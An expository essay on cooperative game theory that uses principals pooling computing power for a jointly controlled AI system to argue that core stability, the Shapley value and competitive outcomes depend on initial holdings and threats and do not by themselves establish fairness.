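# Mistaking coalitional stability for fairness in jointly controlled AI

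## The core, as a prediction and as a standard

In cooperative game theory, which studies what people or organisations can achieve by acting in groups, the core is the set of ways to divide a joint gain so that no party or group of parties could do better by leaving. Economists use the idea to study trade and the costs of dams, airports and telephone networks. It also applies when several parties control an AI system together, such as companies that pool their chips or governments that fund a common laboratory. A division in the core is stable because no one gains by leaving. Whether a division will last is a separate question from whether it is fair, and evidence on one often has no bearing on the other, although people sometimes take stability as a sign of fairness.

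In a simple example, three principals, A, B and C, hold 60, 30 and 10 percent of the computing power. (A principal is a party whose interests a jointly controlled AI system should serve.) They can pool their computing power to run one AI system, or split up and run smaller ones. The example assumes that a system's output grows with the square of its computing power, so doubling the power quadruples the output, and that the principals can transfer output freely among themselves. Squaring makes pooling worthwhile and keeps the arithmetic short, but it isn't an estimate of how real systems scale.

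### What a coalition can secure alone

A coalition is any group of principals, from one of them to all of them, that could act together. Three principals can form seven. The worth of a coalition S, or v(S), is the total that S can secure by itself, and the list of all such totals is the characteristic function. Choose units so that the joint system produces 100. Then

v(S) = 100 × (S's share of the computing power)².

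A alone has a worth of 100 × 0.6² = 36, and A and B together have 100 × 0.9² = 81. If all three worked separately, they would produce 36 + 9 + 1 = 46, so cooperation among all three adds 54.

An allocation is a division among the principals of what the joint system produces, or of control over it. Let x stand for an allocation and x(S) for the total that the members of S receive under it. The allocation is feasible if it hands out no more than there is, that is, if x(ABC) ≤ v(ABC). A coalition blocks an allocation when it could make all its members better off by acting alone. When payoffs are transferable, this comes down to one inequality:

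S blocks x if x(S) < v(S).

In that case S could leave, pay each member what it was already getting, and still have something to share out. The core is the set of feasible allocations that no coalition blocks:

x(ABC) = v(ABC), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The equals sign is there because the full group would block any allocation that left part of the output unused. Some payoffs, such as vetoes or board seats, cannot be transferred between principals at a fixed rate. For these cases, *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) replaces the single number v(S) with the set of all payoff combinations that S can achieve for its members. S blocks an allocation if this set contains a combination that every member of S prefers to that allocation.

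Here are the seven coalitions, with what each would receive under two possible divisions.

| Coalition | Worth alone, v(S) | Receives under (60, 30, 10) | Receives under equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 60 | 33.3 |
| B | 9 | 30 | 33.3 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 33.3 |
| A and B | 81 | 90 | 66.7 |
| A and C | 49 | 70 | 66.7 |
| B and C | 16 | 40 | 66.7 |
| A, B and C | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The division (60, 30, 10), which pays each principal in proportion to its computing power, is in the core. Every coalition gets at least its worth, and the closest call is A and B, who receive 90 and could make 81. Equal division is not in the core. A would get 33.3 and could have 36 by leaving, so A alone blocks it. (A and B could also block it as a pair.)

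The core contains many divisions besides the proportional one. Since the three payments must add up to 100, the minimum for any pair sets a maximum for the remaining principal. A and B need at least 81 between them, so C can get at most 19. Similarly, B can get at most 51 and A at most 84. The core therefore consists of every division that pays A between 36 and 84, B between 9 and 51, and C between 1 and 19. One such division is (84, 9, 7), where B gets exactly what it would have made alone and so gains nothing from cooperating. Another is (36, 51, 13), where B gets more than A with half of A's chips.

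All these limits come from what the principals hold at the start, and different holdings would give a different core. The lecture notes *The Edgeworth Conjecture* make the same point about trade, where initial holdings determine which exchanges are possible. The limits also depend on the assumption, which Serrano spells out, that the principals left behind cannot stop a departing coalition from getting its v(S).

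### When no division is stable

Some games have an empty core, which means that every feasible division gives some coalition a reason to leave. Serrano's example is a majority vote among three players, in which any two can take a prize worth 1 and a player alone gets nothing. The AI equivalent would be a system that any two of three principals can vote to take over, keeping what it produces.

To hold the group together, an allocation would have to give every pair at least 1. Adding those three conditions counts each player's payment twice, so the payments must total at least 1.5, but the players have only 1 to divide. The bargaining can continue indefinitely. If A and B agree on half each, C can offer A 0.6 to switch sides and keep 0.4. B, who now has nothing, can then offer C an even split, which leaves A looking for a partner. Serrano describes an empty core as a situation of "strong instability".

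This can happen even when there are substantial gains from cooperating. Young (1985) gives an example in *Cost Allocation*. Three users need a service that costs 6 to supply to any one of them, 7 to any pair and 11 to all three. Serving all three together is cheapest, since serving a pair and a single user separately would cost 13. But no pair will pay more than 7 between them, so the three will pay at most 10.5 in total, which is 0.5 less than the service costs.

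Bondareva and Shapley independently found an exact test for whether a core is empty in the 1960s. Suppose that the principals could split their time between coalitions, with each coalition running for some fraction of the time and all its members present throughout. For transferable payoffs, the core is non-empty if and only if no such timetable would produce more than the full group does by working together all the time. In the majority game, running each of the three pairs half the time would yield 1.5, which is more than the full group's 1, so the core is empty. In the computing example, the best the principals can do without the full group is to keep A and B together and leave C by itself, which yields 82. The full group produces 100, so a stable division exists.

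### Two claims about one set of inequalities

The core can be read as a prediction that free negotiation will end in a core allocation. It can also be read as a normative claim that a core allocation is fair, or that an allocation outside the core is unfair. Both readings use the same mathematics, so it is easy to establish one and then assert the other.

Observed agreements can confirm or refute the prediction. Suppose that A, B and C sign a contract for equal division, that A knows it could have 36 by leaving and is free to leave, and that the three renew the contract year after year. That would count against the predictive reading, but not conclusively, because the estimate of v(S) may be wrong. A gives up only 2.7 by staying, and moving its staff and data could easily cost more than that. Experimenters in a laboratory can fix the worth of each coalition in advance, but elsewhere any test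 of the core also depends on estimates of what the parties could do alone.

Serrano also makes the prediction conditional on "unfettered coalitional interaction", meaning that any group can meet, make an offer and leave. He describes a model by Perry and Reny (1994) that illustrates how free the talks have to be. Negotiation runs in continuous time, so anyone may speak at any moment. A speaker names a coalition that includes the speaker and proposes payments for its members. If they all accept, they leave with those payments and the others carry on; otherwise anyone can make a new proposal. When the game and all its smaller versions have non-empty cores, a class of the model's equilibria coincides with the core. Serrano points out that a fixed order of speaking would typically favour whoever spoke first, which would rule out some core outcomes. Actual talks over a shared AI system would have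 agendas, chairs and confidentiality agreements, and these restrictions alone could lead to an outcome outside the core.

None of this evidence bears on the normative reading. Even if every consortium settled on a core allocation, that would be evidence about how consortia bargain, not about whether the weaker members got their due. Supporting the normative reading requires a moral argument, such as that each group is entitled to whatever it could produce alone, so paying it less wrongs its members. Refuting it requires showing that the argument fails or that its consequences are unacceptable. Because 33.3 < 36, A has a reason to leave whether it bought its chips or stole them, but it has a legitimate complaint only if it has a right to the 36.

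The normative reading also combines two claims, that every core allocation is fair and that every allocation outside the core is unfair, and a person can accept one without the other. Under the first claim, (84, 9, 7) and (36, 51, 13) are both fair, although A receives more than twice as much in one allocation as in the other. A person who finds that hard to accept can keep only the second claim. Equal division in the computing example would still be unfair under that claim, though at least some people would want to defend it.

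The majority game causes more trouble for the weaker claim. Its core is empty, so the claim implies that every division is unfair, even equal thirds among three identical players. An empty core makes sense as a prediction that deals will keep collapsing unless something outside the model, such as contract law or exhaustion, holds one in place. But it is very odd to conclude from it that no division is fair. One could reply that the core is a standard of fairness only when it is non-empty. But if a group wrongs its members by giving them less than they could get elsewhere, it is unclear why this should stop being wrong when every division does it to somebody.

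### The Shapley value and a disputed classification

Serrano presents the core as the "positive" answer to the question of who gets what, meaning that it predicts or describes. His normative answer is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in his 1953 doctoral dissertation. It gives each party its average contribution over all orders in which the full group could be assembled. The moral idea, as Serrano puts it, is that those who contribute more to the groups they belong to should receive more.

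In the computing example, A, B and C can join in six orders. A adds 36 if it comes first, which happens in two of them. It adds 72 if it joins B, 48 if it joins C, and 84 if it comes last, which also happens in two. The average is (36 + 36 + 72 + 48 + 84 + 84) / 6 = 60. The same calculation gives 30 for B and 10 for C, so (60, 30, 10) is the Shapley value as well as a core allocation.

The overlap occurs because the example's game is convex, meaning that the more members a coalition already has, the more a newcomer adds to it. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, proved that in a convex game the value sits at the centre of gravity of the core's corner points. Examples of this kind need care because someone who defends (60, 30, 10) as fair may be relying on the averaging argument, on the fact that nobody can profit by leaving, or on a feeling that payment should follow contribution.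 In a convex game, the speaker never has to choose between these reasons.

Other games do force a choice between the Shapley value and a stable division. The textbook chapter *The Core* describes three adventurers dividing 1,000 gold coins. None can win anything alone, but the first and second could win 900 as a pair, the first and third 400, and the second and third 600. The Shapley value, which gives each adventurer their average contribution, is (350, 450, 200). The first two would get 800 together, so they would rather leave and take 900. The division (350, 600, 50) would keep all three together, but the third adventurer would get only a quarter of their average contribution.

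*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a starker example, a three-agent game whose core is the single allocation (0, 0, 1) and whose Shapley value is (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The third agent can produce 1 with the help of either of the others, but no agent can produce anything alone, and the first two can produce nothing together. For example, one principal might hold the only licence to run a model, while two others each own a big enough data centre. If one data-centre owner received 0.1, the licence holder and the other owner would have at most 0.9 between them, so they could leave, produce 1 together and both be better off. The same reasoning applies to any positive share, so competition drives both owners' shares to zero. This is quite believable as a forecast, since the licence holder needs only one data centre and can play the two owners off against each other. But it takes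 a further argument to show that the owner who supplies the data centre deserves nothing for it.

The same paper recommends the Shapley value for credits that serve as learning signals. It recommends the core for checking whether a federation of independently owned agents is stable, because the core describes what each agent "can insist on". This is close to how Serrano divides the uses of the two concepts, except that a learning signal, like a stability check, doesn't need to be fair.

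Serrano warns that his classification may oversimplify and that authors sometimes disagree about it. The warning has technical support, because the mathematics does not settle whether the core or the Shapley value is a prediction or a standard. Theorists usually defend a normative solution by deriving it from axioms, but the core can be derived from axioms too. The central axiom, consistency, requires that if some players take their payments and leave, the solution stays the same for those who remain, who may still buy the services of those who left at those payments. Theorists usually support a prediction by building a bargaining game that has it as an equilibrium, and they have built such games for the Shapley value.

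The literature on cost sharing shows how close the core's use as a prediction is to its use as a standard. Young traces an early version of the core to the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American agency that built dams in the 1930s and had to split their cost among navigation, flood control and power. In thousands of dollars, a system for navigation alone would have cost 163,520, a system for the other two purposes 367,370, and the combined system 412,584. Under the stand-alone test, navigation should pay no more than the 163,520 it would cost by itself. Under the incremental test, it should pay at least the extra cost of including it, which is 412,584 − 367,370 = 45,214. Young describes stand-alone tests as incentives for voluntary cooperation and incremental tests as a matter of equity, because a purpose that pays less than its extra cost is subsidized by the others. He notes that the two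 tests, applied to every group of purposes, are equivalent whenever the charges exactly cover the total cost.

The equivalence also holds in the computing example. A and B would leave if C got more than 19, which is also the most that C adds to what they could make without it. A person can therefore object to C getting 25 because the deal would collapse or because C would take more than it contributes. In the Tennessee case, only the second kind of objection had much force, because navigation and flood control were purposes of a single federal agency and neither could leave and build its own dam. The core inequalities were used there as a standard of fairness from the beginning, so they needed a moral defence.

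*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) combines the two uses in choosing how to pay creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content. It adopts the least core, a relaxed version of the core for games in which the core may be empty. The least core minimizes the largest incentive any group has to leave. The paper's reason for choosing it over the Shapley value is to prevent any subset of creators "from being systematically under-compensated for their contribution". Low incentives to leave make an arrangement stable, but treating them as a sign of fair pay requires the premise that a group deserves at least what it could earn alone. That premise may well be right for creators, but it does not follow from the mathematics of the least core.

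### Edgeworth's final settlements

Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, the economist who first described the core, did not think it determined what was fair. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he studied how self-interested parties make and remake contracts, and he noted that his analysis applied to the political struggle for power as well as the commercial struggle for wealth. He called a contract a settlement if the parties to it could not all agree to change it. A settlement was final if, in addition, nobody could upset it by making a new contract with others in the field. Game theorists now call the set of final settlements the core. Serrano credits Gillies with rediscovering it for game theory in the 1950s, and HET Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract*, a history of the idea, credits Martin Shubik with reviving it in economics in 1959.

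In Edgeworth's simplest case, Robinson Crusoe hires Friday, and the two negotiate both the wage and the amount of labour. Across a range of possible bargains, neither can do better unless the other does worse. At one end Friday does no better than he would by working for himself, and at the other Crusoe does no better than he would without Friday. Edgeworth saw deadlock as the characteristic evil of such a situation. Adding employers and workers narrows the range, because anyone with poor terms can deal with someone else. With unlimited numbers on both sides, the range closes and competition alone determines the terms.

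With few parties, a range of divisions remains stable. The same is true when people bargain in blocs. Edgeworth argued that a field of 1,000 people organised into associations of 100 would leave as much undecided as a field of ten individuals. A handful of principals negotiating over one AI system is clearly few enough for this to apply. A might receive anything between 36 and 84, which is an example of what Edgeworth called indeterminate contract.

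Edgeworth was scathing about what settles the terms when competition leaves them open. In a market where each master can hire one servant and each servant can serve one master, he wrote, the terms depend on haggling, obstinacy and "other incalculable and often disreputable accidents". Economists had tolerated the results of competition because they seemed to come from impersonal forces, as in physics. "Of justice and humanity there was no pretence", but there was at least neutrality. If the outcome among a few bargainers turned out to be "the throw of a die loaded with villainy", that neutrality would be lost, and people would start to demand a principle of arbitration. Edgeworth expected that demand in politics as much as in commerce, between nations and classes as well as firms.

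Edgeworth thought the arbitrator should choose the arrangement with the greatest total utility for the parties. He considered appeals to justice too vague to divide a joint product. One writer on cooperatives had proposed that the workers take the net product and pay the manager a salary, and Edgeworth asked why this was more equitable than any number of other splits. He showed that the utilitarian arrangement is always one of the final settlements, and he recommended choosing it from among them for its "moral peculiarities". His moral principle was therefore separate from his analysis of bargaining, which had left the choice among settlements open.

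Edgeworth tried to show that self-interested parties would accept such a ruling. He suggested that after enough experience of bargaining, each side might feel that it had about as good a chance of one settlement as of another, and both might then choose the certainty of the utilitarian settlement over an uncertain outcome. The assumption of even odds is the weak point, because a party that expects to bargain well has no reason to make that choice. HET Website's *Determinacy Restored* quotes the economist Peter Newman's view that the attempt "cannot be judged a success", and also describes later theories that pick a point in the core by other means, such as the bargainers' patience and persuasive power.

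If a unit of output counts as a unit of utility for each of the three principals, total utility is 100 at every division that uses up the output, so Edgeworth's principle cannot choose among them. Suppose instead that each extra unit is worth less to a principal the more it already has, in the same way for all three. (Edgeworth would not have granted this; he thought that some people had a greater capacity for happiness than others and should get more.) Total utility is then highest at equal division. Equal division is a settlement in Edgeworth's sense, because no change would suit all three, but it is not final, because A would leave. An arbitrator who wants a ruling that will hold must maximize total utility within the core, which gives (40.5, 40.5, 19). The limit of 19 on C's share has nothing to do with utility; it exists because A and B own 90 percent of the computing power and can make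 81 without C.

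## How initial holdings decide which allocations are stable

In the example, A, B and C differ only in the chips they own. The squared output and the freedom of any group to leave apply equally to all three principals, so repeating the calculation with the chips owned differently shows how much of the result depends on ownership.

### From ownership to a limit on each share

The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is what its members could produce with their combined holdings. Who owns what must therefore be settled before anyone can write down the characteristic function v. The economists Dutta and Ray make this order explicit in their model, where a society first learns its members' endowments and only then faces a game with a worth for each coalition.

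Principals in a shared AI project may disagree about what each would take if it left. Suppose A, B and C have moved their chips into a data centre that belongs to a joint company. What a departing principal takes then depends on the company's charter, even though the chips and the output are the same under every charter. If the charter returns the chips that each principal put in, A leaves with 60 percent of them and v(A) is 36. If it gives every departing shareholder a third of the chips, v(A) is only 11.1. If anyone who leaves forfeits everything, v(S) is zero for every group smaller than all three, and any way of sharing out the 100 is in the core.

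The limits on the shares of A, B and C are cases of a general rule. Write N for the full group and x_i for the payment to principal i. The others must receive at least v(N without i), so

x_i = v(N) − x(N without i) ≤ v(N) − v(N without i),

and since i can also leave alone,

v(i) ≤ x_i ≤ v(N) − v(N without i).

The lower limit is what *i* can achieve alone, and the upper limit is what the others would lose without *i*. For A, the lower limit is 36 and the upper limit is 100 − 16 = 84.

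In this example, a principal with a share s of the chips has a lower limit of 100s² and an upper limit of 100 − 100(1 − s)², or 100(2s − s²). The midpoint is 100s, so each principal's range is centred on its percentage of the chips, which is 60 for A, 30 for B and 10 for C. Skill or luck in bargaining can move A up or down by up to 24, and C by up to 9, but A's worst stable outcome (36) is still nearly twice C's best (19).

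With three principals, these limits describe the whole core, because the condition for each pair is the same as the upper limit for the principal left out. With four or more, groups of intermediate size add conditions. The upper limits on the other principals can also guarantee a principal more than its own lower limit. In the game of the three adventurers, the first has a lower limit of zero because it can win nothing alone, but every core allocation pays it at least 300 of the 1,000 coins, because the second can get at most 600 and the third at most 100.

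### The same system with different owners

If each principal instead holds a third of the chips and nothing else changes, the joint system still produces 100. A single principal can produce 100 × (1/3)² = 11.1 alone, and a pair can produce 100 × (2/3)² = 44.4. Equal division, which A could block in the original game, becomes stable because it gives each principal 33.3 and each pair 66.7. The division (60, 30, 10) is no longer stable. C can block it alone, because 10 is less than 11.1, and B and C can block it together, because they receive 40 and could produce 44.4.

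Neither game includes the principals' needs, effort or plans for the output, so these can't explain the reversal. If (60, 30, 10) was fair before the change and unfair after it, ownership of the chips must account for the difference, and anyone who thinks that has to explain why ownership matters morally.

Even with equal holdings, however, a stable allocation can be unequal. Each principal can receive anything from 11.1 to 55.6, and (55.6, 33.3, 11.1) is a core allocation even though the game records no difference between the three principals. Equal division can also be stable when holdings are unequal. With 50, 30 and 20 percent of the chips, A is worth 25 alone and A and B are worth 64 together. Equal thirds give A 33.3 and the pair 66.7, so neither has a reason to reject them. More generally, equal division is stable in this game as long as the largest holder has no more than about 58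 percent of the chips and the smallest has at least 18.4 percent.

In the last variant, C's 10 percent goes to B, so that A has 60 percent and B has 40. A and B can now produce the full 100 by themselves, so the upper limit on C's share is 100 − 100 = 0, and every core allocation gives C nothing. If C received even 1, A and B would have 99 between them and could do better by leaving. The same would be true however A and B split the chips.

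| Chips held by A, B, C (%) | Core range for A | Core range for B | Core range for C | Shapley value | Who blocks equal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | 36 to 84 | 9 to 51 | 1 to 19 | (60, 30, 10) | A; A and B |
| 50, 30, 20 | 25 to 75 | 9 to 51 | 4 to 36 | (50, 30, 20) | nobody |
| 33.3 each | 11.1 to 55.6 | 11.1 to 55.6 | 11.1 to 55.6 | (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) | nobody |
| 60, 40, 0 | 36 to 84 | 16 to 64 | 0 | (60, 40, 0) | A; A and B |

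A principal, by definition, doesn't have to own chips. C could be a country whose people will be affected by the system as much as anyone in A or B. The core allocations would still give C nothing, because v(S) depends on what C can add, not on C's interests.

Legal rights can change which divisions are stable without moving any chips. Suppose a law forbids linking different owners' chips without C's consent. On their own, A and B can then only run separate systems, which produce 36 + 16 = 52, so the upper limit on C's share rises from 0 to 48. Because the law helps determine which divisions are stable, the stability of the resulting division can't be a reason for thinking that the law was just.

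### The Shapley value depends on holdings too

Someone who dislikes these results might hope to escape them by using the Shapley value. But in the original game it is (60, 30, 10), and the match with the percentages of chips is no accident. Let a, b and c stand for the three shares of computing power. The joint output is

100(a + b + c)² = 100(a² + b² + c² + 2ab + 2ac + 2bc).

The term a² is what A can make alone, and 2ab is the extra that comes from combining A's chips with B's. In half of the possible orders A joins after B, and in the other half B joins after A, so the Shapley value splits that extra equally. A therefore receives

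100(a² + ab + ac) = 100a(a + b + c) = 100a,

since the shares add up to 1. Whatever the holdings are, each principal's Shapley value equals its percentage of the chips. A principal with no chips gets zero, just as it does in the core.

The exact match between the Shapley value and the holdings depends on output growing with the square of computing power. If output grew with the cube, the Shapley value would be about (55.8, 32.4, 11.8), which gives the smaller holders slightly more. So the choice of solution concept and the technology both affect how much holdings count. But the core and the Shapley value are both calculated from the same characteristic function, which already includes the holdings. The Shapley value replaces the wide range of possible bargaining outcomes with a single allocation, but ownership still influences that allocation.

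### Markets with many traders

In an exchange economy, people start with bundles of goods and trade them, rather than dividing a single output. A coalition blocks an allocation if it can redistribute its members' own initial goods in a way they all prefer. In *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, Aumann (1964) describes the members as exchanging what they brought "as if the other traders were not present".

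Economists compare the core of such an economy with its competitive allocations. In a competitive allocation, traders buy and sell at prices that make supply equal demand, and each trader's budget is the market value of what they initially owned. Every competitive allocation is in the core. To see why, suppose a group could leave and give each member something better. At the market prices, each better bundle must cost more than the member's budget, or the member would have bought it already. Together, the bundles would cost more than everything the group initially owned, so the group cannot supply them.

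The converse fails in small economies, where the core usually contains many other allocations, but Edgeworth argued that it becomes true as the number of traders grows. A worked example in *The Edgeworth Conjecture* can be restated for AI labs. One lab starts with 2 units of chips and 1 of data, and another with 1 of chips and 2 of data. Each lab's output is the square root of the product of its chips and data, so each makes 1.41 alone. If they trade until no further gain is possible, each has as many chips as data and their outputs add up to 3. Neither will accept less than 1.41, so any split that gives each lab between 1.41 and 1.59 is in the core.

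Suppose there are now two labs of each kind, with the data-rich labs getting 1.45 each and the chip-rich labs 1.55. Two data-rich labs and one chip-rich lab could leave together with 4 units of chips and 5 of data, which would yield √20, or about 4.47. That is more than the 4.45 they get under the split, so they block it. With two labs of each kind, any split that gives either kind less than 1.472 per lab is unstable. With five of each kind, the minimum rises to 1.491. As the number of labs grows, the only split that remains stable is 1.5 each, which is also the competitive result.

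Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that this happens in a wide class of economies. Suppose that every trader in an economy has the same number of exact copies. Under standard assumptions about preferences, only the competitive allocations remain in the core no matter how many copies there are. Aumann instead modeled a continuum of traders, like the points on a line, each too small to affect the market. In that model the core and the set of competitive allocations are identical, and Aumann notes that this is false for any finite number of traders.

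These theorems make the core far more useful for prediction, because they narrow a wide range of possible bargains to one or a few. But the competitive result depends on who owned what at the start. Suppose the totals of chips and data in the example stay the same, but each lab of the first kind starts with 2.5 units of chips and 1.5 of data, and each lab of the second kind with 0.5 and 1.5. The competitive price is still one unit of chips for one of data, and the labs still trade half a unit of each. But the first kind now ends up with an output of 2 and the second with 1. As the number of labs grows, the core shrinks toward that division just as it shrank toward 1.5 each, which makes the prediction more precise but doesn't make the division fairer.

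Switching to the Shapley value makes little difference here either. Hart's *Values of Perfectly Competitive Economies* surveys the Value Equivalence Theorem and its extensions, which link the Shapley value to competitive equilibrium in economies with many agents, each relatively insignificant.

The core may not narrow this way among principals who share an AI system, because they may be few and some may be very large. Aumann gives General Motors as an example of a participant too important for the continuum model, and a company with 60 percent of the computing power is another. The theorem in *The Edgeworth Conjecture* also assumes constant returns to scale, so that doubling all inputs doubles output. In the computing example, doubling the chips quadruples output, and adding more principals doesn't narrow the core in the same way. With 100 principals who each hold 1 percent of the chips,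 a core allocation could give one of them as little as 0.01 or as much as 1.99, when a proportional share would be 1. Pooling is so advantageous that hardly any group can credibly threaten to leave, so a great many divisions remain in the core.

### Fair if the starting point is fair

These theorems support a fairness claim if we add the premise that the initial distribution of goods is equitable. A group that receives less than it could have made from its own goods then has a legitimate complaint, so an allocation outside the core is unfair to at least one group. No group can block a competitive allocation, so competitive allocations are fair to every group. In large economies, trading at market prices also adds little bias, because it leads to nearly the same allocations as free bargaining between groups. These conclusions do not follow if the initial distribution is unjust.

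Under standard assumptions, a society with an unjust starting point can reach any efficient allocation by transferring income and then letting the market operate. But the allocations it reaches through large transfers are rarely in the core of the original economy. If transfers gave everything to one person, everyone else would have good reason to leave with what they originally owned. Transfers towards equality have the same problem. In the second version of the labs example, a transfer could bring every lab to 1.5, but a lab of the first kind can make 1.94 without trading, so it would block the equal result. *Core allocations and small income transfers* (Anderson, 2010) shows that any core allocation of an exchange economy is equivalent, for most agents, to a competitive allocation with only small transfers.

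Stability therefore depends on whether redistribution comes before or after groups have the chance to leave. If a new law permanently moves half a unit of chips and half a unit of data from each lab of the first kind to one of the second, the labs are back at the original holdings and 1.5 each is a competitive result. If labs of the first kind can still leave with what they had before the law, 1.5 each is unstable. The final distribution is the same in both cases, so someone who judges fairness by final outcomes will see no difference between them.

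In large economies, core allocations treat traders of the same type equally, which resembles fairness. Hüsseinov (1998), in *Equitable nature of core allocations in atomless economies*, proves a version of this result for economies in which every agent is negligible, and "equitable" in the title refers to this equal treatment. In economies built from copies of the same set of traders, the result holds because if one copy did worse than another, the worst-treated trader of each type could leave together and each take the average bundle for their type. But traders belong to the same type only if they have the same preferences and the same initial goods. A person who wants the same things as a neighbour but started with less belongs to a different type, so equal treatment within types does not protect that person.

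The protection can be weak even among people with equal holdings. *The core in the housing market model with fractional endowments* (2025) studies economies where people trade fractional shares of houses. There is always a core allocation (one where no group can make all its members better off) that gives identical assignments to people with identical preferences and endowments. But in some of these economies, every such core allocation leaves someone preferring the assignment of someone else with the same endowment.

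Some theorists have responded by narrowing what counts as a complaint. A common test of fairness is that nobody should prefer another person's bundle to their own. Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia (2025) argue in *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory* that this is not a sensible requirement in unequal societies, and propose that envy is justified only between people with the same initial resources. In one of their examples, two people have the same tastes, but one starts with (2, 1) of two goods and the other with (1, 1). After trading at competitive prices, the first has (1.75, 1.17) and the second has (1.25, 0.83). The second would rather have the first's bundle, but under their definition this envy is not justified. Every competitive allocation passes the revised test because the test rules out any complaint from a person who started with less. That restriction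 is reasonable if the starting positions were fair, but otherwise it assumes the fairness it is supposed to test.

Thomson (1980), in *Equity in Exchange Economies*, observes that when the initial allocation favours certain agents, the results of equitable trade will generally reflect this. Calling the trade fair and blaming any inequity on the initial position leaves that position unexamined. To judge it, Thomson suggests swapping the initial bundles among the agents and seeing how the outcome changes. In a basic version of the test, a final allocation fails if some swap would make somebody better off whatever the subsequent trade led to.

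Every core allocation in the original computing example fails this test. If C had A's chips and A had C's, C would get at least 36, but the most C can get in the original core is 19. But with holdings of 50, 30 and 20 percent, equal division passes, because even a principal who swapped into the 50 percent position might get only 25, less than the 33.3 it already has. So an allocation can pass when holdings are somewhat unequal, provided the inequality doesn't affect the result too strongly. Thomson's approach gives no one a right to their initial endowment. Anyone who believes that A is entitled to its chips, perhaps because it built them, will object that what C would get under a swap is irrelevant. This disagreement is about property, so calculating the core can't settle it.

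### Competitive equilibrium without survival

Most textbook models of competitive markets assume that everyone could survive without trading. Since nobody has to accept a trade that leaves them worse off, everyone then survives with trade too. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, drop this assumption and find that the standard results still hold with some adjustments. Competitive equilibria exist and are efficient, even though some people may starve to death in them, and in an economy with a continuum of agents these equilibria coincide with the core.

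Their main example is a farming economy in which each unit of food takes fixed amounts of land and labour. In a version with round numbers, one unit of land and one unit of labour together produce one unit of food. Each of 300 people can supply up to 4 units of labour and needs 1 unit of food to live. Two hundred of them own 3 units of land each, and the other 100 own none.

The owners have more than enough labour to farm all 600 units of land themselves. An extra worker would add nothing to the harvest, so the competitive wage is zero. Each owner grows and eats 3 units of food, and the 100 landless people earn nothing and die. The harvest is 600, twice what it would take to keep everyone alive.

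This allocation is in the core. The landless cannot block it alone, because they have no land. They can't recruit any owners either, since an owner who shared food with them would have less than 3. Like C with no chips in the computing example, they have an upper limit of zero, because the others can produce just as much without them. The allocation is also efficient in the economist's sense, because feeding the landless would require some owner to eat less. Coles and Hammond conclude that such starvation is not a market failure, and they treat it as evidence that efficiency is an inadequate ethical standard without a judgment about distribution or extreme poverty.

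This case is a clear counterexample to the claim that every core allocation is fair. A defender of the claim could say that the land must have been acquired unjustly, and that the theory condemns the acquisition, not the trading. But that concedes that fairness depends on something other than stability. The defender could instead say that if the owners acquired their land justly, it is fair for them to let the others starve beside a surplus. Some people may accept that, but they will need an argument about the strength of property rights, and the fact that the landless can't form a blocking coalition does not support that argument.

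The model is static, whereas deaths from malnutrition are gradual and often come through disease, and famines unfold as crops fail and prices rise. Coles and Hammond acknowledge this limitation but expect that a dynamic model would not change the main lessons. They also think private charity is unreliable, because each donor can leave the giving to others.

In their example, the remedies that work change what people own or receive. If the 300 people had 2 units of land each, all of them could grow enough to live on. A tax of half the rent from land, paid out equally, would also save everyone. Each person would receive 1 unit of food, and each owner would end up with 2.5. Subsidising the price of food with taxes on land or wages does nothing in this model, because producers' prices rise to absorb the subsidy and consumers pay the same price as before. This result depends on the fixed proportions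 of land and labour.

An owner who could avoid the tax by withdrawing with their land would have 3 units of food instead of 2.5. So relative to the original holdings, any single owner blocks the allocation in which everyone lives, and that allocation will last only if the government can collect the tax from owners who would rather leave.

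## How the power to threaten changes what is stable

The landowner who leaves to avoid the tax will have 3 units of food only if nobody burns the crop. Calculations of what a coalition can secure alone usually assume that the people it leaves behind will neither help nor harm it. In many negotiations they could do either, so the coalition's worth depends on how they behave, and computing the core requires an assumption about that behavior.

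Suppose again that A, B and C each hold a third of the chips. One principal can produce 11.1 alone, two can produce 44.4 together, and all three can produce 100. Now suppose that A can also halve whatever the others produce without it, without any loss to itself. Perhaps A wrote the software that schedules work on everyone's chips, and can make it run badly for any project that excludes A. A has no more chips than before, and the joint system still produces 100. But it is now unclear whether B and C would have 44.4 or 22.2 if they left together.

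### The alpha, beta and gamma versions

Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024) survey the main answers in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*. Aumann proposed two of them in 1959. The alpha version of v(S) is what S can guarantee itself. S chooses a plan, the outsiders respond by doing as much damage as they can, and S picks the plan that leaves it with the most after that damage:

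v^α(S) = max over S's plans of [min over the outsiders' plans of S's total payoff].

The beta version is what the outsiders cannot stop S from getting. Here the outsiders choose their most damaging plan first, and S makes the best reply it can:

v^β(S) = min over the outsiders' plans of [max over S's plans of S's total payoff].

When A can halve the others' output whatever they do, both formulas give B and C 22.2. The two versions differ when it helps to know the other side's plan. Suppose that B and C can run their system at either of two sites, and that A can disrupt only one site. If B and C must choose first, A disrupts the site they chose, so the alpha worth is 22.2. If A must choose first, B and C use the other site, so the beta worth is 44.4. (If both sides may choose at random, B and C can expect 33.3 and the order stops mattering.)

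In both formulas the outsiders harm S as much as possible, even if they suffer for it themselves. Chander and Tulkens (1997) use a different assumption, now known as the gamma version, in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*. The outsiders split up and each pursues its own interest, while the members of S do what is best for S as a group. The worth v^γ(S) is what S receives in a Nash equilibrium, where all these choices are best replies to one another.

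A coalition with a lower worth can block fewer allocations, so more pessimistic assumptions produce larger cores. S can't do worse by seeing the outsiders' plan before choosing its own, so its beta worth is at least its alpha worth. Outsiders who pursue their own interests can't hurt S more than outsiders who only try to hurt it, so its gamma worth is at least its beta worth. Any allocation stable under gamma is therefore stable under beta, and any allocation stable under beta is stable under alpha. Chakrabarti and colleagues state this result for games in which the outsiders always have exactly one equilibrium response.

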